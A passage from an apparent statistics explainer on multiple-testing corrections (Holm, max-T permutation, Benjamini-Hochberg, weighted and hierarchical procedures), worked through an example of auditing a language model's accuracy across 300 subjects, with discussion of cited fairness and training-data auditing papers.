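The looser cut-offs do not raise the FWER above α. When the procedure flags its first intact subject, it has previously flagged only degraded ones, so all m₀ intact subjects are still on the list and the cut-off is at most α/m₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one intact subject to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. Each does so with probability at most α/m₀, so the probability that any does is at most α, again without assuming independence.

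In the running example, Holm improves only slightly on Bonferroni. After three flags, the cut-off has moved from 0.05/300 to 0.05/297, which yields about one additional true flag in every hundred scans. Holm helps much more when degradation is widespread. If 200 of the 300 subjects had enormous deficits, the cut-off for the other 100 would be about three times as loose as Bonferroni's. Bonferroni's only advantage over Holm is that it is easier to explain.

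Holm's procedure can give two subjects the same adjusted p-value even when the evidence for them differs. The auditor multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it. In the table above, the second subject gets 4 × 0.011 = 0.044. The third would get 3 × 0.013 = 0.039, so the auditor raises it to 0.044 as well. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, gives a real example in which three pairs of models all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

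### Using the correlation between subjects

Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for the worst possible correlation between tests. The max-T method, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, instead uses the data to estimate how large a scan's largest deficit would be by chance.

Suppose the auditor collects the answers in 40 batches. Each batch contains five questions from every subject, and both models answer them under the same conditions. The auditor then takes these steps:

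1. Divide each subject's measured deficit by its standard error, which gives 300 z-values.
2. Toss a coin for each batch. On heads, swap the labels "audited" and "baseline" on every answer in the batch, across all subjects at once.
3. Recompute the 300 z-values and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and count the real labels as one more shuffle.
5. Find the smallest value that the largest z-value reaches in no more than 5% of the shuffles, and flag every subject whose real z-value is at least that high.

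A false alarm happens only if the largest z-value among the intact subjects reaches the cut-off. If swapping labels makes no difference to the intact subjects, their real maximum is one draw from their shuffled maxima, and it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Including the degraded subjects in the shuffled maxima can only raise the cut-off.

When subjects rise and fall together, the largest of 300 z-values behaves like the largest of a smaller number of independent ones, so the cut-off falls. In an extreme case, if the 300 subjects formed 30 groups of ten with perfect correlation within each group, the auditor would effectively be running 30 tests. The cut-off would fall to 9.3 points, raising power against a 10-point deficit from 33.5% to 59%.

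Realistic correlations between subjects help less. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, power would be about 45%. At a correlation of 0.1, the cut-off would fall by less than a tenth of a point.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, simulated ten real effects among 100 to 10,000 tests. The Westfall-Young procedure had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's, with the largest gains when there were many tests and high correlations. But the correlations within blocks of 50 tests were 0.6 to 0.9, which is probably much higher than an auditor would find between 50 different subjects. The paper also proves that, as the number of tests grows, the procedure's cut-off approaches the best single cut-off available to someone who already knew the correlations and which hypotheses were true.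 The proof assumes that real effects are rare and that correlation occurs only within fairly small blocks.

The auditor has to shuffle in units that span the subjects. If they tossed a separate coin for every question, and each question belonged to one subject, the shuffled results for chemistry and physics would be independent even if the real ones were not, and the gain would disappear. The method also can't identify a shift that affects every batch equally, such as a general decline in the new version. The auditor still needs the median or the empirical null for that.

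### When swapping labels is valid

The method depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labels must leave the joint distribution of the results for the intact subjects unchanged. Corradini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing*, stress that this condition must hold even when other hypotheses are false, and that equal distributions for each separate outcome are not enough.

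An audited model could have the same average accuracy as the baseline and still violate this condition. Suppose it does slightly better than the baseline in 39 batches, but a server fault makes it fail badly across many subjects in the fortieth. Swapping the labels would turn that very bad batch into a very good one, which the real process never produces. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds exactly.

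Permutation is also unsuitable when the auditor predicts the baseline from question difficulty, because there is no second set of answers to swap. Geneticists have a similar problem when they adjust for patients' characteristics. According to *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016), exchangeability generally fails in regression problems, although researchers can shuffle within groups when the characteristics fall into a few categories.

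Rare refusals cause a milder problem. When most counts are zero or one, many shuffles have the same maximum, and counting all these ties against the auditor makes the test too strict. Corradini and colleagues break the ties by comparing the second-largest value in each shuffle. Their version keeps every flag the ordinary method would give and had more power in simulations with rare yes-or-no outcomes.

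### What counts as the family

All of these methods require the auditor to decide which tests belong together. This set is called the family, and its size can matter more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm. Testing both accuracy and refusals on 300 subjects takes 600 tests, and testing the accuracy of four models on the same subjects takes 1,200. The auditor could also divide the subjects into ten fields of 30 and correct within each field.

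| Bonferroni family | Required deficit | Power against 10 points | Chance of any false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 subjects | 11.3 points | 33.5% | at most 5% |
| 300 subjects × 2 outcomes | 11.9 points | 27% | at most 5% |
| 300 subjects × 4 models | 12.4 points | 22% | at most 5% |
| 10 separate families of 30 subjects | 9.3 points | 59% | 38% |

Splitting the scan into ten families, one per field, nearly doubles the power, but it limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% only within each field. Across all ten fields, the risk of at least one false alarm is 38%.

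*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the family should include all the tests from which the researcher picks results to emphasize because their p-values are small. An auditor who intends to publish the worst subjects in the whole scan is choosing from all 300, so the family includes even the subjects the report omits. If the auditor would report on chemistry separately whatever the other fields showed, they can correct for the 30 chemistry subjects alone. Tests of refusal rates count toward the family if a high rate could become a headline finding, but not if the auditor uses them only to help interpret a drop in accuracy.

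Under this rule, a family can contain far fewer tests than the study runs. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a hypothetical animal experiment with 96 tests, of which only eight need a correction. The researchers would not single out results from the others, some of which involve a treatment already known to work. An auditor could likewise leave out of the family any subjects that the developer openly restricts, if the scan includes them only to check that the test can detect a restriction.

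Existing evaluations of language models differ in which tests they correct together. The example in *evalci* corrected for all 36 comparisons between nine models, although it highlighted only the eight between neighbors in the ranking. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 tests, over four models and 18 subjects, of whether a model's accuracy changed with the persona involved. Five differences were significant before correction, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas, such as sex or ethnicity. A single correction for all 720 tests would have been stricter.

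The auditor has to fix the family before seeing any results. The subject with the 30-to-10 split has an adjusted p-value of 0.24 in a family of 300 and 0.02 in a family of 30, so an auditor who had seen the data could flag it by treating its field as a separate family. If nobody had degraded any subject and the auditor always chose the field with the smallest p-value as the family, the chance of a false alarm would be 39% rather than 5%.

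An auditor can have a sensible reason for a grouping without having chosen it in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that, without preregistration, researchers can convince even themselves that they had always meant to focus on a particular result. *Prognostic and Spatial Organization of Tertiary Lymphoid Structures in Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, a cancer study, reports a dated record for one family of 12 tests and acknowledges that the reasons for its other groupings do not show that they were chosen before the data were examined. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the list of subjects, outcomes and models, along with the correction, before asking the first question.

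## Benjamini–Hochberg and the share of flags that are false

An auditor who plans to retest every flagged subject can tolerate false alarms if they make up only a small share of the list. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that limits this share on average. In the running example, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) finds nearly twice as many degraded subjects as Bonferroni, and about one flag in ten is a false alarm. The textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes Holm's procedure as natural for confirming claims and BH as natural for screening.

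### The procedure on ten p-values

The auditor chooses a level q for the FDR, such as 10%, and then

1. sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the k-th smallest with its own line, k × q/m;
3. finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its line;
4. flags that subject and every subject with a smaller p-value, or flags nothing if no p-value reaches its line.

Here is a scan of ten subjects at q = 10%, where the lines are 0.01, 0.02 and so on:

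| Rank k | p-value | Line | At or below its line? | Flag | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | yes | yes | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | yes | yes | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.05 | no | yes | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.06 | yes | yes | 0.097 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | no | no | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | no | no | 0.51 |
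| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | no | no | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | no | no | 0.85 |

BH flags six subjects, including the fifth, whose p-value is above its own threshold. This happens because BH finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, here the sixth, and flags every subject up to that rank. Holm's procedure would have stopped at the first p-value above its threshold under that method.

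To see why this is reasonable, suppose the auditor flags every subject with a p-value up to 0.058. Ten intact subjects would produce 10 × 0.058 = 0.58 false alarms on average, which is 9.7% of the six flags. A cut-off of 0.052 would give 0.52 false alarms among five flags, or 10.4%. The looser cut-off has the lower estimated share of false flags because it adds a sixth flag while raising the expected number of false alarms by only 0.06. BH picks the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimated share at or below q.

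Whether BH flags a subject therefore depends on the other subjects' results. If the sixth p-value had been 0.061, BH would have flagged only four subjects and not the fifth, even though the fifth's own p-value was unchanged.

Bonferroni and Holm at 5% each flag one of the ten subjects. Part of the difference comes from the level, because at 10% each would flag two. BH at 5% would also flag two.

To get the adjusted p-values in the last column, the auditor multiplies each p-value by m/k and lowers any result that is higher than the one after it to match. A subject's adjusted p-value is the smallest q at which BH would flag it. SciPy's *false_discovery_control* does this calculation, and its documentation includes an example from the 1995 paper. A trial of two treatments for heart attacks produced 15 p-values for cardiac and other events, nine of them below 5%. Bonferroni at 5% leaves three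 significant results, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. BH at 5% adds a fourth, whose p-value of 0.0095 is below its line of 0.0133. This fourth result was the most important one in the original study and the basis for its conclusion that the new treatment had lower in-hospital mortality.

### Why the false share stays below q

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent subjects. For one intact subject, let r be the number of flags BH would raise if that subject's p-value were zero. Lowering the p-value of a subject that BH already flags doesn't change the number of flags, so whenever BH flags this subject, it raises exactly r flags in total. BH flags the subject exactly when its real p-value is at most rq/m.

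Because the subjects are independent, r carries no information about the subject's own p-value. BH therefore flags the subject with probability at most rq/m. When it does, the subject makes up 1/r of the list, so its expected contribution to the false share is at most

(rq/m) × (1/r) = q/m.

The r cancels, which is why the auditor can let the data choose the cut-off. A looser cut-off admits more false alarms, but each one is a smaller part of a longer list. Adding up the contributions of the m₀ intact subjects gives

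FDR ≤ q × m₀/m ≤ q.

For continuous p-values the first inequality is an equality, so BH at 10% has an FDR of 9.7% in the running example, where 290 of the 300 subjects are intact. Exact tests on small counts, such as McNemar's test on rare refusals, tend to give p-values that are larger than necessary, which makes the FDR lower still.

### Results in the running example

With 300 subjects and q = 10%, the first line is at one in 3,000, and it moves up by the same amount with each additional flag. In a typical scan, the cut-off t settles where the expected number of flags meets the line:

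290t + 10 × Φ(3.16 − z(t)) = 300t/0.10.

Here z(t) is the z-value with a one-sided p-value of t, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the number of false alarms and the second is the number of true flags. The solution is t = 0.0023, which corresponds to a measured deficit of 8.95 points.

| Method | Required deficit | Expected true flags | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
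| No correction, 5% level | 5.2 points | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| BH at 10% | about 8.95 points | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| BH at 5% | about 9.9 points | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 11.3 points | 3.4 | 0.05 |

(The BH figures hold the cut-off at its typical value. In practice it moves from scan to scan, which raises the average number of false alarms slightly.)

The subject with 30 disagreements against the audited model and 10 in its favor had a p-value of 0.0008, too large for Bonferroni to flag in a scan of 300 subjects. BH flags it if at least two other subjects have p-values of 0.001 or less, because its threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.001. BH needs about 355 questions per subject to detect 93.5% of the degraded subjects, while Bonferroni needs about 520.

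BH helps little when deficits are small. If the ten degraded subjects were only 5 points below the baseline, BH would find about one of them every two scans on average, and more than half of scans would flag nothing. Too few subjects would have p-values small enough to move the cut-off much beyond the first line.

BH can flag smaller deficits when more subjects are degraded. With a hundred subjects degraded by 10 points, the cut-off would fall to a deficit of about 5.8 points and BH would find 91 of them. With only one degraded subject, BH would rarely get past its first and strictest threshold, and would find that subject about 40% of the time.

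An auditor can exploit this behavior, even by accident. Suppose they add 50 subjects that the developer openly restricts, all with very large deficits. BH flags all 50, which loosens the cut-off for every other subject. Among the original 300 subjects, the expected number of true flags rises to 8.6 and the expected number of false alarms to 5.3. The FDR for the whole list is still only 8%, but 38% of the new findings, those among the original 300, are false. This is another reason to leave subjects with known restrictions out of the family.

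### An average over many audits

Because the FDR is an average, the share of false alarms in an individual list can be much lower or higher. In the running example, about half of all BH lists contain no false alarms and about one in six contains two or more, but the auditor can't tell which kind they have.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a subset of the list. If BH flags seven subjects and the auditor publishes only the two in biology, the expected share of false flags among those published may exceed 10%. A provider could fairly ask to see the full list.

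If the provider is honest everywhere, the FDR is the probability of flagging anything, as Wang notes. For BH at 10% with independent subjects, this probability is exactly 10%. When BH does flag something, it usually flags only one subject, but that is enough for a false accusation. On average, one in ten audits of honest providers would make such an accusation.

### Subjects just past the cut-off

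A 10% FDR applies to the flagged subjects as a group. An individual subject's chance of being a false alarm is much lower than 10% if its deficit is huge and much higher if it barely makes the list.

The local false discovery rate is the probability that a subject with a given result is intact. By Bayes' rule, it is the density of intact subjects at that result divided by the density of all subjects:

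lfdr(d) = 290 f₀(d) / (290 f₀(d) + 10 f₁(d)).

In the running example, f₀ is a normal density centered on a deficit of zero and f₁ is one centered on 10 points, both with a standard deviation of 3.16 points. Since 3.16² is 10, the ratio f₁(d)/f₀(d) simplifies to exp(d − 5), with d in percentage points. Dividing the formula through by 10 f₀(d) gives

lfdr(d) = 29/(29 + exp(d − 5)).

At the BH cut-off of 8.95 points, exp(3.95) is 52, so the local false discovery rate is 29/81, or 36%.

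| Measured deficit | Probability that the subject is intact |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 80% |
| 8.95 points (BH cut-off) | 36% |
| 10 points | 16% |
| 12 points | 2.6% |
| 15 points | 0.1% |

The FDR stays below 10% because most flagged subjects are well past the cut-off, where false alarms are rare. But an auditor who calls the last subject on the list degraded will be wrong more than a third of the time.

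*The edge of discovery* (2022) found the same problem when it repeated the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. In some settings, BH at 5% kept the expected share of false flags in the whole list at or below 5%, yet the flag with the largest p-value was false more than 30% of the time. Whether to keep such a flag depends on the harm of a false discovery relative to the benefit of a true one. At 30%, keeping these flags means accepting almost one false discovery for every two true ones.

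The calculation above assumes that ten subjects are degraded and that each has lost 10 points, which a real auditor doesn't know. The auditor can try to estimate the two densities from the scan's results, but the estimate matters most in the tail, where a scan of 300 subjects has only a handful of observations. BH avoids this problem because it doesn't need a model of the degraded subjects. A reasonable compromise is to run BH, report the measured deficits, and mark the subjects close to the cut-off as doubtful.

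### Correlated subjects

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the bound of q × m₀/m holds not only for independent subjects but also under a kind of positive correlation called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that a higher p-value for one intact subject never makes high p-values for the others less likely. One-sided normal tests with no negative correlations meet this condition, so BH is valid for most of the correlations an auditor would expect, such as those from shared skills or a temporary server fault.

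Individual lists become less reliable, though. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of measured deficits acts like a shared shift of around 1 point in either direction. About 17% of the flags are false in a scan with an upward shift of 1 point, compared with about 2% when the shift is downward. An upward shift of 2 points is rare, but it raises the share to about 39%. The average across scans is still within the 10% limit.

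An auditor might use two-sided tests to look for any change in accuracy, up or down. BH can fail to control the FDR for two-sided normal tests under some correlations, although statisticians had long believed otherwise and simulations supported them. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gives a counterexample in which BH at 1% has an FDR above 1.04% when the number of tests is large. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof after about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked it.

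In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a common factor moves the true nulls in one direction and the real effects in the other. When the factor makes the real effects look larger, BH flags more of them and loosens its cut-off. The factor also pushes the true nulls below zero, where a two-sided test can count them as significant but a one-sided test would not. The excess is tiny in this example, so it gives an auditor little reason to abandon BH, but it rules out a general guarantee.

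Negative correlations can also arise in a one-sided scan. If the auditor subtracts the average deficit across all 300 subjects from each subject's deficit, one subject's bad luck makes the others look slightly better, and each pair has a correlation of about −0.003. The theorem on positive dependence then no longer applies exactly, but correlations this weak are unlikely to matter.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the p-values. It is BH with q divided by the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 6.28 for 300 subjects. The sum comes from the worst case, in which BH flags exactly r subjects whenever an intact subject's p-value falls between the thresholds for r − 1 and r flags. The p-value has probability q/m of falling in each such interval, and the false alarm is then 1/r of the list. Adding over all r, each intact subject contributes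 q/m times the harmonic sum to the FDR. Summing over the intact subjects in the running example gives an upper limit of 61% on the FDR for BH at 10%.

Protecting against this worst case is expensive. In the running example, Benjamini–Yekutieli at 10% finds about 3.5 of the ten degraded subjects, barely more than Bonferroni at 5%. On the ten p-values above, it flags one subject instead of six. An auditor who mainly expects positive correlations loses a lot of power for protection they probably don't need. (A variant called e-BH, which uses e-values in place of p-values, also allows any dependence and appears in a later section.)

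### Estimating the share of intact subjects

BH's actual FDR is q multiplied by the share of intact subjects, so BH is stricter than necessary when many subjects are degraded. If the auditor knew this share, they could run BH at q divided by that share and still keep the FDR at q. Hemerik points out that the share is usually unknown.

John Storey proposed in 2002 that researchers estimate it from the large p-values. Half of all intact subjects should have p-values above 0.5, whereas a clearly degraded subject almost never will. The auditor counts the p-values above 0.5 and doubles the count to estimate the number of intact subjects. More generally, for any threshold λ,

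estimated share = (number of p-values above λ)/(m × (1 − λ)).

With independent subjects, adding one to the count preserves the FDR guarantee, provided the auditor flags nothing with a p-value above λ.

In the running example, about 145 p-values exceed 0.5, so the estimated share of subjects that are not degraded is 290/300, or 97%. BH then runs at 10.3% instead of 10%, which changes almost nothing. The estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the adjustment in any one scan is mostly noise. With a hundred degraded subjects, the estimate would be 67%, and BH would run at 15%. It would find about 94 of them instead of 91, but false alarms would rise from 6.5 to 10.4.

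Storey's method is also sensitive to correlation. In the earlier example with a shared upward shift of 1 point, only 37% of intact subjects have p-values above 0.5, so the auditor would estimate that 71% of subjects are intact. The auditor would then loosen the cut-off when there were already too many false alarms, and the false share would rise from 17% to 23%. If degradation is rare, as in the running example, plain BH is the better choice.

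Storey also introduced the q-value. A subject's q-value is the smallest estimated share of false flags across all cut-offs that would flag that subject. If the auditor assumes that all subjects are intact when making these estimates, the q-value equals the BH adjusted p-value.

A subject's q-value is the average probability of a false flag across that subject and all those with stronger evidence, though people often read it as the probability that the subject's own flag is false. In the running example, a subject at the BH cut-off has a q-value of about 10%, but the probability that its own flag is false, called the local false discovery rate, is 36%.

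BH treats all subjects alike, although an auditor may have reason to suspect some more than others. The next section covers a weighted version that uses those suspicions.

### Flagging groups in fairness audits

Several audit methods from 2026 use BH to decide which parts of a model's behavior to flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to demographic groups, testing whether a measure of model performance for each group differs from a reference value by more than a chosen margin.

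The p-values come from empirical likelihood, a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data. It weights the observations as equally as possible while making the group's disparity match the null hypothesis. If the resulting weights are very uneven, the data fit the null poorly. In a one-sided test, the p-value is half the upper tail probability of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

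The paper proves that BH controls the share of false flags in large samples if the groups don't overlap and the reference value is known, which makes the p-values independent. The simulation of the flagging step used only two groups, with 2,000 repetitions for each setting. The highest false-flag rate was 1.6%, below the 5% target, but a result from two groups is weak evidence about a scan of hundreds of subjects.

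The researchers then applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They measured how often the people it labeled high-risk reoffended. With a margin of 1 percentage point, BH flagged African-American men under 25 for having a higher rate than white defendants. Compared with the overall average, it flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45 for having lower rates. Some of these groups are defined by sex and age and others by race and age, so the groups tested probably overlap, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is probably a minor concern, because overlap tends to produce positive correlations, and BH remains valid under those in one-sided tests.

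*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper by three of the same four researchers, distinguishes between certifying that a group exceeds the margin and screening for groups that might. The certification test keeps its error rate at or below the chosen level for every disparity within the margin. The screening tests allow more false alarms near the margin to miss fewer violations.

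A simulation combined each test with BH at 5% across 26 separate groups of about 38 observations each, 1,000 in total. Every group was exactly at the margin, so any flag was false. The certification test flagged at least one group in 5% of runs, and the more sensitive of two screening tests did so in 90% of runs. With only 100 runs, the 5% figure has a standard error of about 2 points, but the difference between the two tests is far too large to be chance.

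When half the groups exceeded the margin by a quarter of a standard deviation, the screening test detected 58% of these real violations, compared with 19% for the certification test. The false-flag rates were 15.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The paper presents the screening tests as an exploratory comparison and does not claim that BH would control their errors. BH's guarantee requires valid p-values, so it doesn't hold if an auditor uses scores designed for sensitivity instead.

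The simulation also illustrates that BH has much more power when violations are common. When all 26 groups exceeded the margin by half a standard deviation, or about 3.1 standard errors, the certification test detected 91% of them. A 10-point deficit in the running example is almost the same size in standard errors, but BH finds only 63% of the degraded subjects, despite its looser level of 10%, because only ten of the 300 subjects are degraded.

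### P-values from a shared calibration set

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, used BH to identify documents that a developer had used to train a model. Each null hypothesis is that a document was not in the training data. The auditor gives every document a score, partly based on how well the model predicts its text, and compares it with the scores of calibration documents known to be absent from the training data. If n is the number of calibration documents, the p-value is

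p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high)/(n + 1).

All the p-values depend on the same calibration documents, so if those documents happen to have low scores, every target document looks suspicious. The paper proves that BH still keeps the FDR at or below q × m₀/m if the scores of the calibration documents and the unused target documents are exchangeable given the scores of the documents used in training. The result holds for any number of documents, whereas the guarantees in the two fairness papers require large samples.

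A subject scan could use the same construction, with subjects that the auditor knows to be intact as the calibration set, but it would need many of them. With n calibration subjects, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). In a scan of 300 subjects at q = 10%, BH could therefore flag a single subject only if n were at least 2,999. Even if seven subjects all had the smallest possible p-value, the auditor would need at least 428 calibration subjects to flag them.

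Niu and colleagues tested the method on collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents, drawing 1,000 collections for each setting. In their main experiments, the observed FDR stayed below the 10% target, but power varied widely. For scientific papers used to train Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, BH identified at most about 13% of the training documents, even when every document in the collection had been used. For medical questions and answers used to fine-tune a version of Llama, it identified about 75% of the training records when half the collection had been used, and over 90% at higher shares.

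On the scientific papers, a separate test of whether the whole collection differed from the calibration documents did much better than BH. When half the papers had been used in training, it detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 and in all collections of 100, while BH identified fewer than 10% of the training documents.

The calibration documents have to resemble the target documents that were not used in training. When the researchers calibrated the medical audit with too many long answers, the FDR rose above 10% for collections in which only a tenth of the records had been used. The paper shows that the FDR is at most q × m₀/m + δ if the true joint distribution of the scores assigns probabilities within δ of those of an exchangeable one. The auditor can't calculate δ from the p-values, so has to judge from the source and content of the documents whether the comparison is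 fair.

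## Using subject groups and prior suspicion

An auditor usually knows something about the subjects before the scan, but Bonferroni and BH do not use this knowledge. For example, a provider may have a motive to interfere with only some subjects, and subjects in the same field tend to gain or lose accuracy together. Using this knowledge can recover some of the power lost to correction, but it reduces power when the knowledge is wrong.

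### Giving suspected subjects more weight

Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, adapted BH to prior suspicions. The auditor

1. gives every subject a weight, larger for more suspicious subjects, so that the weights average 1;
2. divides each p-value by its subject's weight;
3. runs BH on the results.

Suppose the auditor suspects 20 of the 300 subjects. Someone who had read the first system card for Fable 5, for example, might have picked machine learning and chip design. If the auditor gives each suspected subject a weight of 5, those 20 take up 100 of the total weight of 300. That leaves 200 for the other 280 subjects, or about 0.71 each.

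| | BH at 10%: true flags | BH at 10%: false alarms | Bonferroni at 5%: true flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 6.3 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Weights, all ten degraded subjects suspected | 8.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Weights, no degraded subject suspected | 5.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

With BH, the auditor finds two more degraded subjects by using a correct list of suspects, and half a subject fewer on average by using a completely wrong one. If the list includes two of the ten degraded subjects, the auditor finds about as many as without it. A random list would include fewer than one on average, so the auditor needs some real information to benefit.

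Weighted BH still keeps the FDR at or below q because the weights average 1. In the proof for ordinary BH, each intact subject contributes at most q/m to the FDR. A weight of w multiplies that limit by w, and since the weights add up to m, the total is still at most q. According to *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025), Ramdas and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighted BH, like ordinary BH, keeps this guarantee under positive regression dependence.

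Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, showed why a mistaken suspicion can reduce power so little. If only a few subjects have large weights, the others keep weights close to 1 and lose little power. With Bonferroni, the power to detect a degraded subject rises from 33.5% to 51% if the auditor suspected it and falls to 30% if not. Weighting works less well with a long list of suspects. If the auditor suspected half of the subjects and kept the same 7-to-1 ratio between the weights, the suspects would have a weight of 1.75 and the rest 0.25. Power would rise to only 39% for a degraded subject the auditor suspected and fall to 22% for any other degraded subject.

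The auditor has to fix the weights before seeing the p-values. Suppose nobody degraded any subject, and the auditor gives a weight of 5 to the 20 subjects with the largest measured deficits. BH at 10% then works like BH at 50% for those subjects, and the chance of a false accusation rises from 10% to about 50%.

Other data can still inform the weights. In Roeder and Wasserman's main example, researchers searching for disease genes weight each test using an earlier study of the same regions of the genome. An auditor could use a scan of an older model version in the same way, as long as the new p-values are independent of the weights. Reusing questions or baseline answers could break that independence.

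Weighting also changes which subjects are more likely to be falsely flagged. An intact subject on the suspect list is seven times as likely to be flagged as an intact subject that is not on it. The auditor should therefore publish the weights and the reasons for them along with the results.

### Testing a field before its subjects

Suppose the 300 subjects form 30 fields of ten, and a new version has lost 3 points in every subject of one field. Each of those subjects has a typical z-value of 0.95, so BH has almost no chance of flagging any particular one. Pooling the field's 2,000 questions reduces the standard error of the average deficit to 3.16/√10 = 1 point, which raises the typical z-value to 3.0. A Bonferroni test across the 30 fields would detect the problem 53% of the time.

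Pooling works badly if only one subject in the field is degraded. If one subject has a 10-point deficit and the other nine have none, the average deficit is 1 point and the pooled z-value is 1.0. The field test detects this less than 3% of the time, whereas Bonferroni on the individual subjects flags the degraded one 33.5% of the time.

In this example, the pooled z-value equals the number of subjects in the field that have lost 10 points. With four such subjects, the field test detects a problem 86% of the time, and the subject-level test flags at least one of them 80% of the time. With three, the subject-level test does better, at 71% versus 53%.

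The auditor could instead judge each field by its smallest p-value, multiplied by ten, so that a single badly degraded subject counts in full. But Bonferroni across the 30 fields would then flag exactly the fields that contain a subject flagged by Bonferroni across all 300 subjects, so this method also misses the broad 3-point loss.

Flagging a field doesn't identify which of its subjects are responsible. Daniel Yekutieli published a procedure for finding them in 2008, and *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) credits it as the first general method of this kind for the FDR. The auditor runs BH on the fields, then separately on the subjects within each flagged field, and doesn't test subjects in the other fields.

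The false discovery rate (FDR) needs a more exact definition when a list may contain both fields and subjects. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) describes three definitions that Yekutieli discussed. The full-tree FDR counts every flag, the level-restricted FDR counts only flags at one level, such as subjects, and the outer-node FDR counts only the most specific findings. A flagged field counts toward the outer-node FDR only if none of its subjects is flagged.

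For independent p-values, Yekutieli proved that the outer-node FDR is at most

2 × D × q × δ*,

where D is the depth of the tree and δ* is a constant that is usually near 1 and never above 1.44, according to *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018). With two levels and δ* = 1, the auditor has to run each BH test at q = 2.5% to keep this limit at 10%.

The independence condition is hard to meet when a scan pools answers, because a field's average uses the same answers as the tests on its subjects. One solution is to use 50 of each subject's 200 questions for the field test and the other 150 for the subject test. The auditor then finds about seven of the ten degraded subjects if they are all in one field, compared with 6.3 for ordinary BH, but almost none if each is in a different field. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery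 rate control* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where Yekutieli's procedure did better than the paper's own method, Focused BH, when the real effects were highly concentrated in the tree and worse when they were more spread out.

### Correcting for the choice of fields

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, a preprint of their 2014 article, let the auditor use the same answers to select fields and to test the subjects within them. They first show what goes wrong without an adjustment. Suppose nobody degraded any subject, and an auditor selects only the fields that contain a p-value below 5%, then applies Bonferroni at 5% within each. With 100 fields of ten subjects, an average of 12% of the selected fields would contain a false alarm. With two subjects per field, the figure would be 51%. Selecting fields for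 their low p-values makes those fields more likely to contain a false alarm.

Their remedy is to make the tests within the selected fields stricter. If the auditor selects R of m fields, they test the subjects in each one at level R × q/m instead of q. With 3 of 30 fields selected and q = 10%, this means running BH within each selected field at 1%. The adjustment limits the average error rate over the selected fields to q if p-values in different fields are independent. It works when each field is selected on its own results, and also when the fields are selected by a usual procedure such as BH.

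Selecting fields first gives the auditor little extra power to name individual subjects. If all ten degraded subjects are in the only selected field, BH runs there at 10%/30. Its thresholds are then 1/3,000, 2/3,000 and so on, the same as for ordinary BH on the whole scan, and it finds about six of the ten. Selecting fields first does let the auditor report a broad loss in a field even when no subject in it is bad enough to flag.

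A limit on the average across fields also does not guarantee the same limit for the combined list. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected families of tests. Thirty-six of them have one finding each, which is correct, and the other four have ten findings each, half of them false. The share of false findings averages 5% across families, but 20 of the 76 findings in the combined list are false, or 26%. The average is more useful to a chemist who reads only the chemistry results, while a provider responding to the whole list would care more about the 26%.

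### Shrinking estimates instead of correcting p-values

A hierarchical model uses the groups without first choosing which ones to test. It treats the true deficits in a field as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data, and pulls each measured deficit toward the field's average. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the standard error is σ, the estimate for a subject with measured deficit d is

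μ + (d − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

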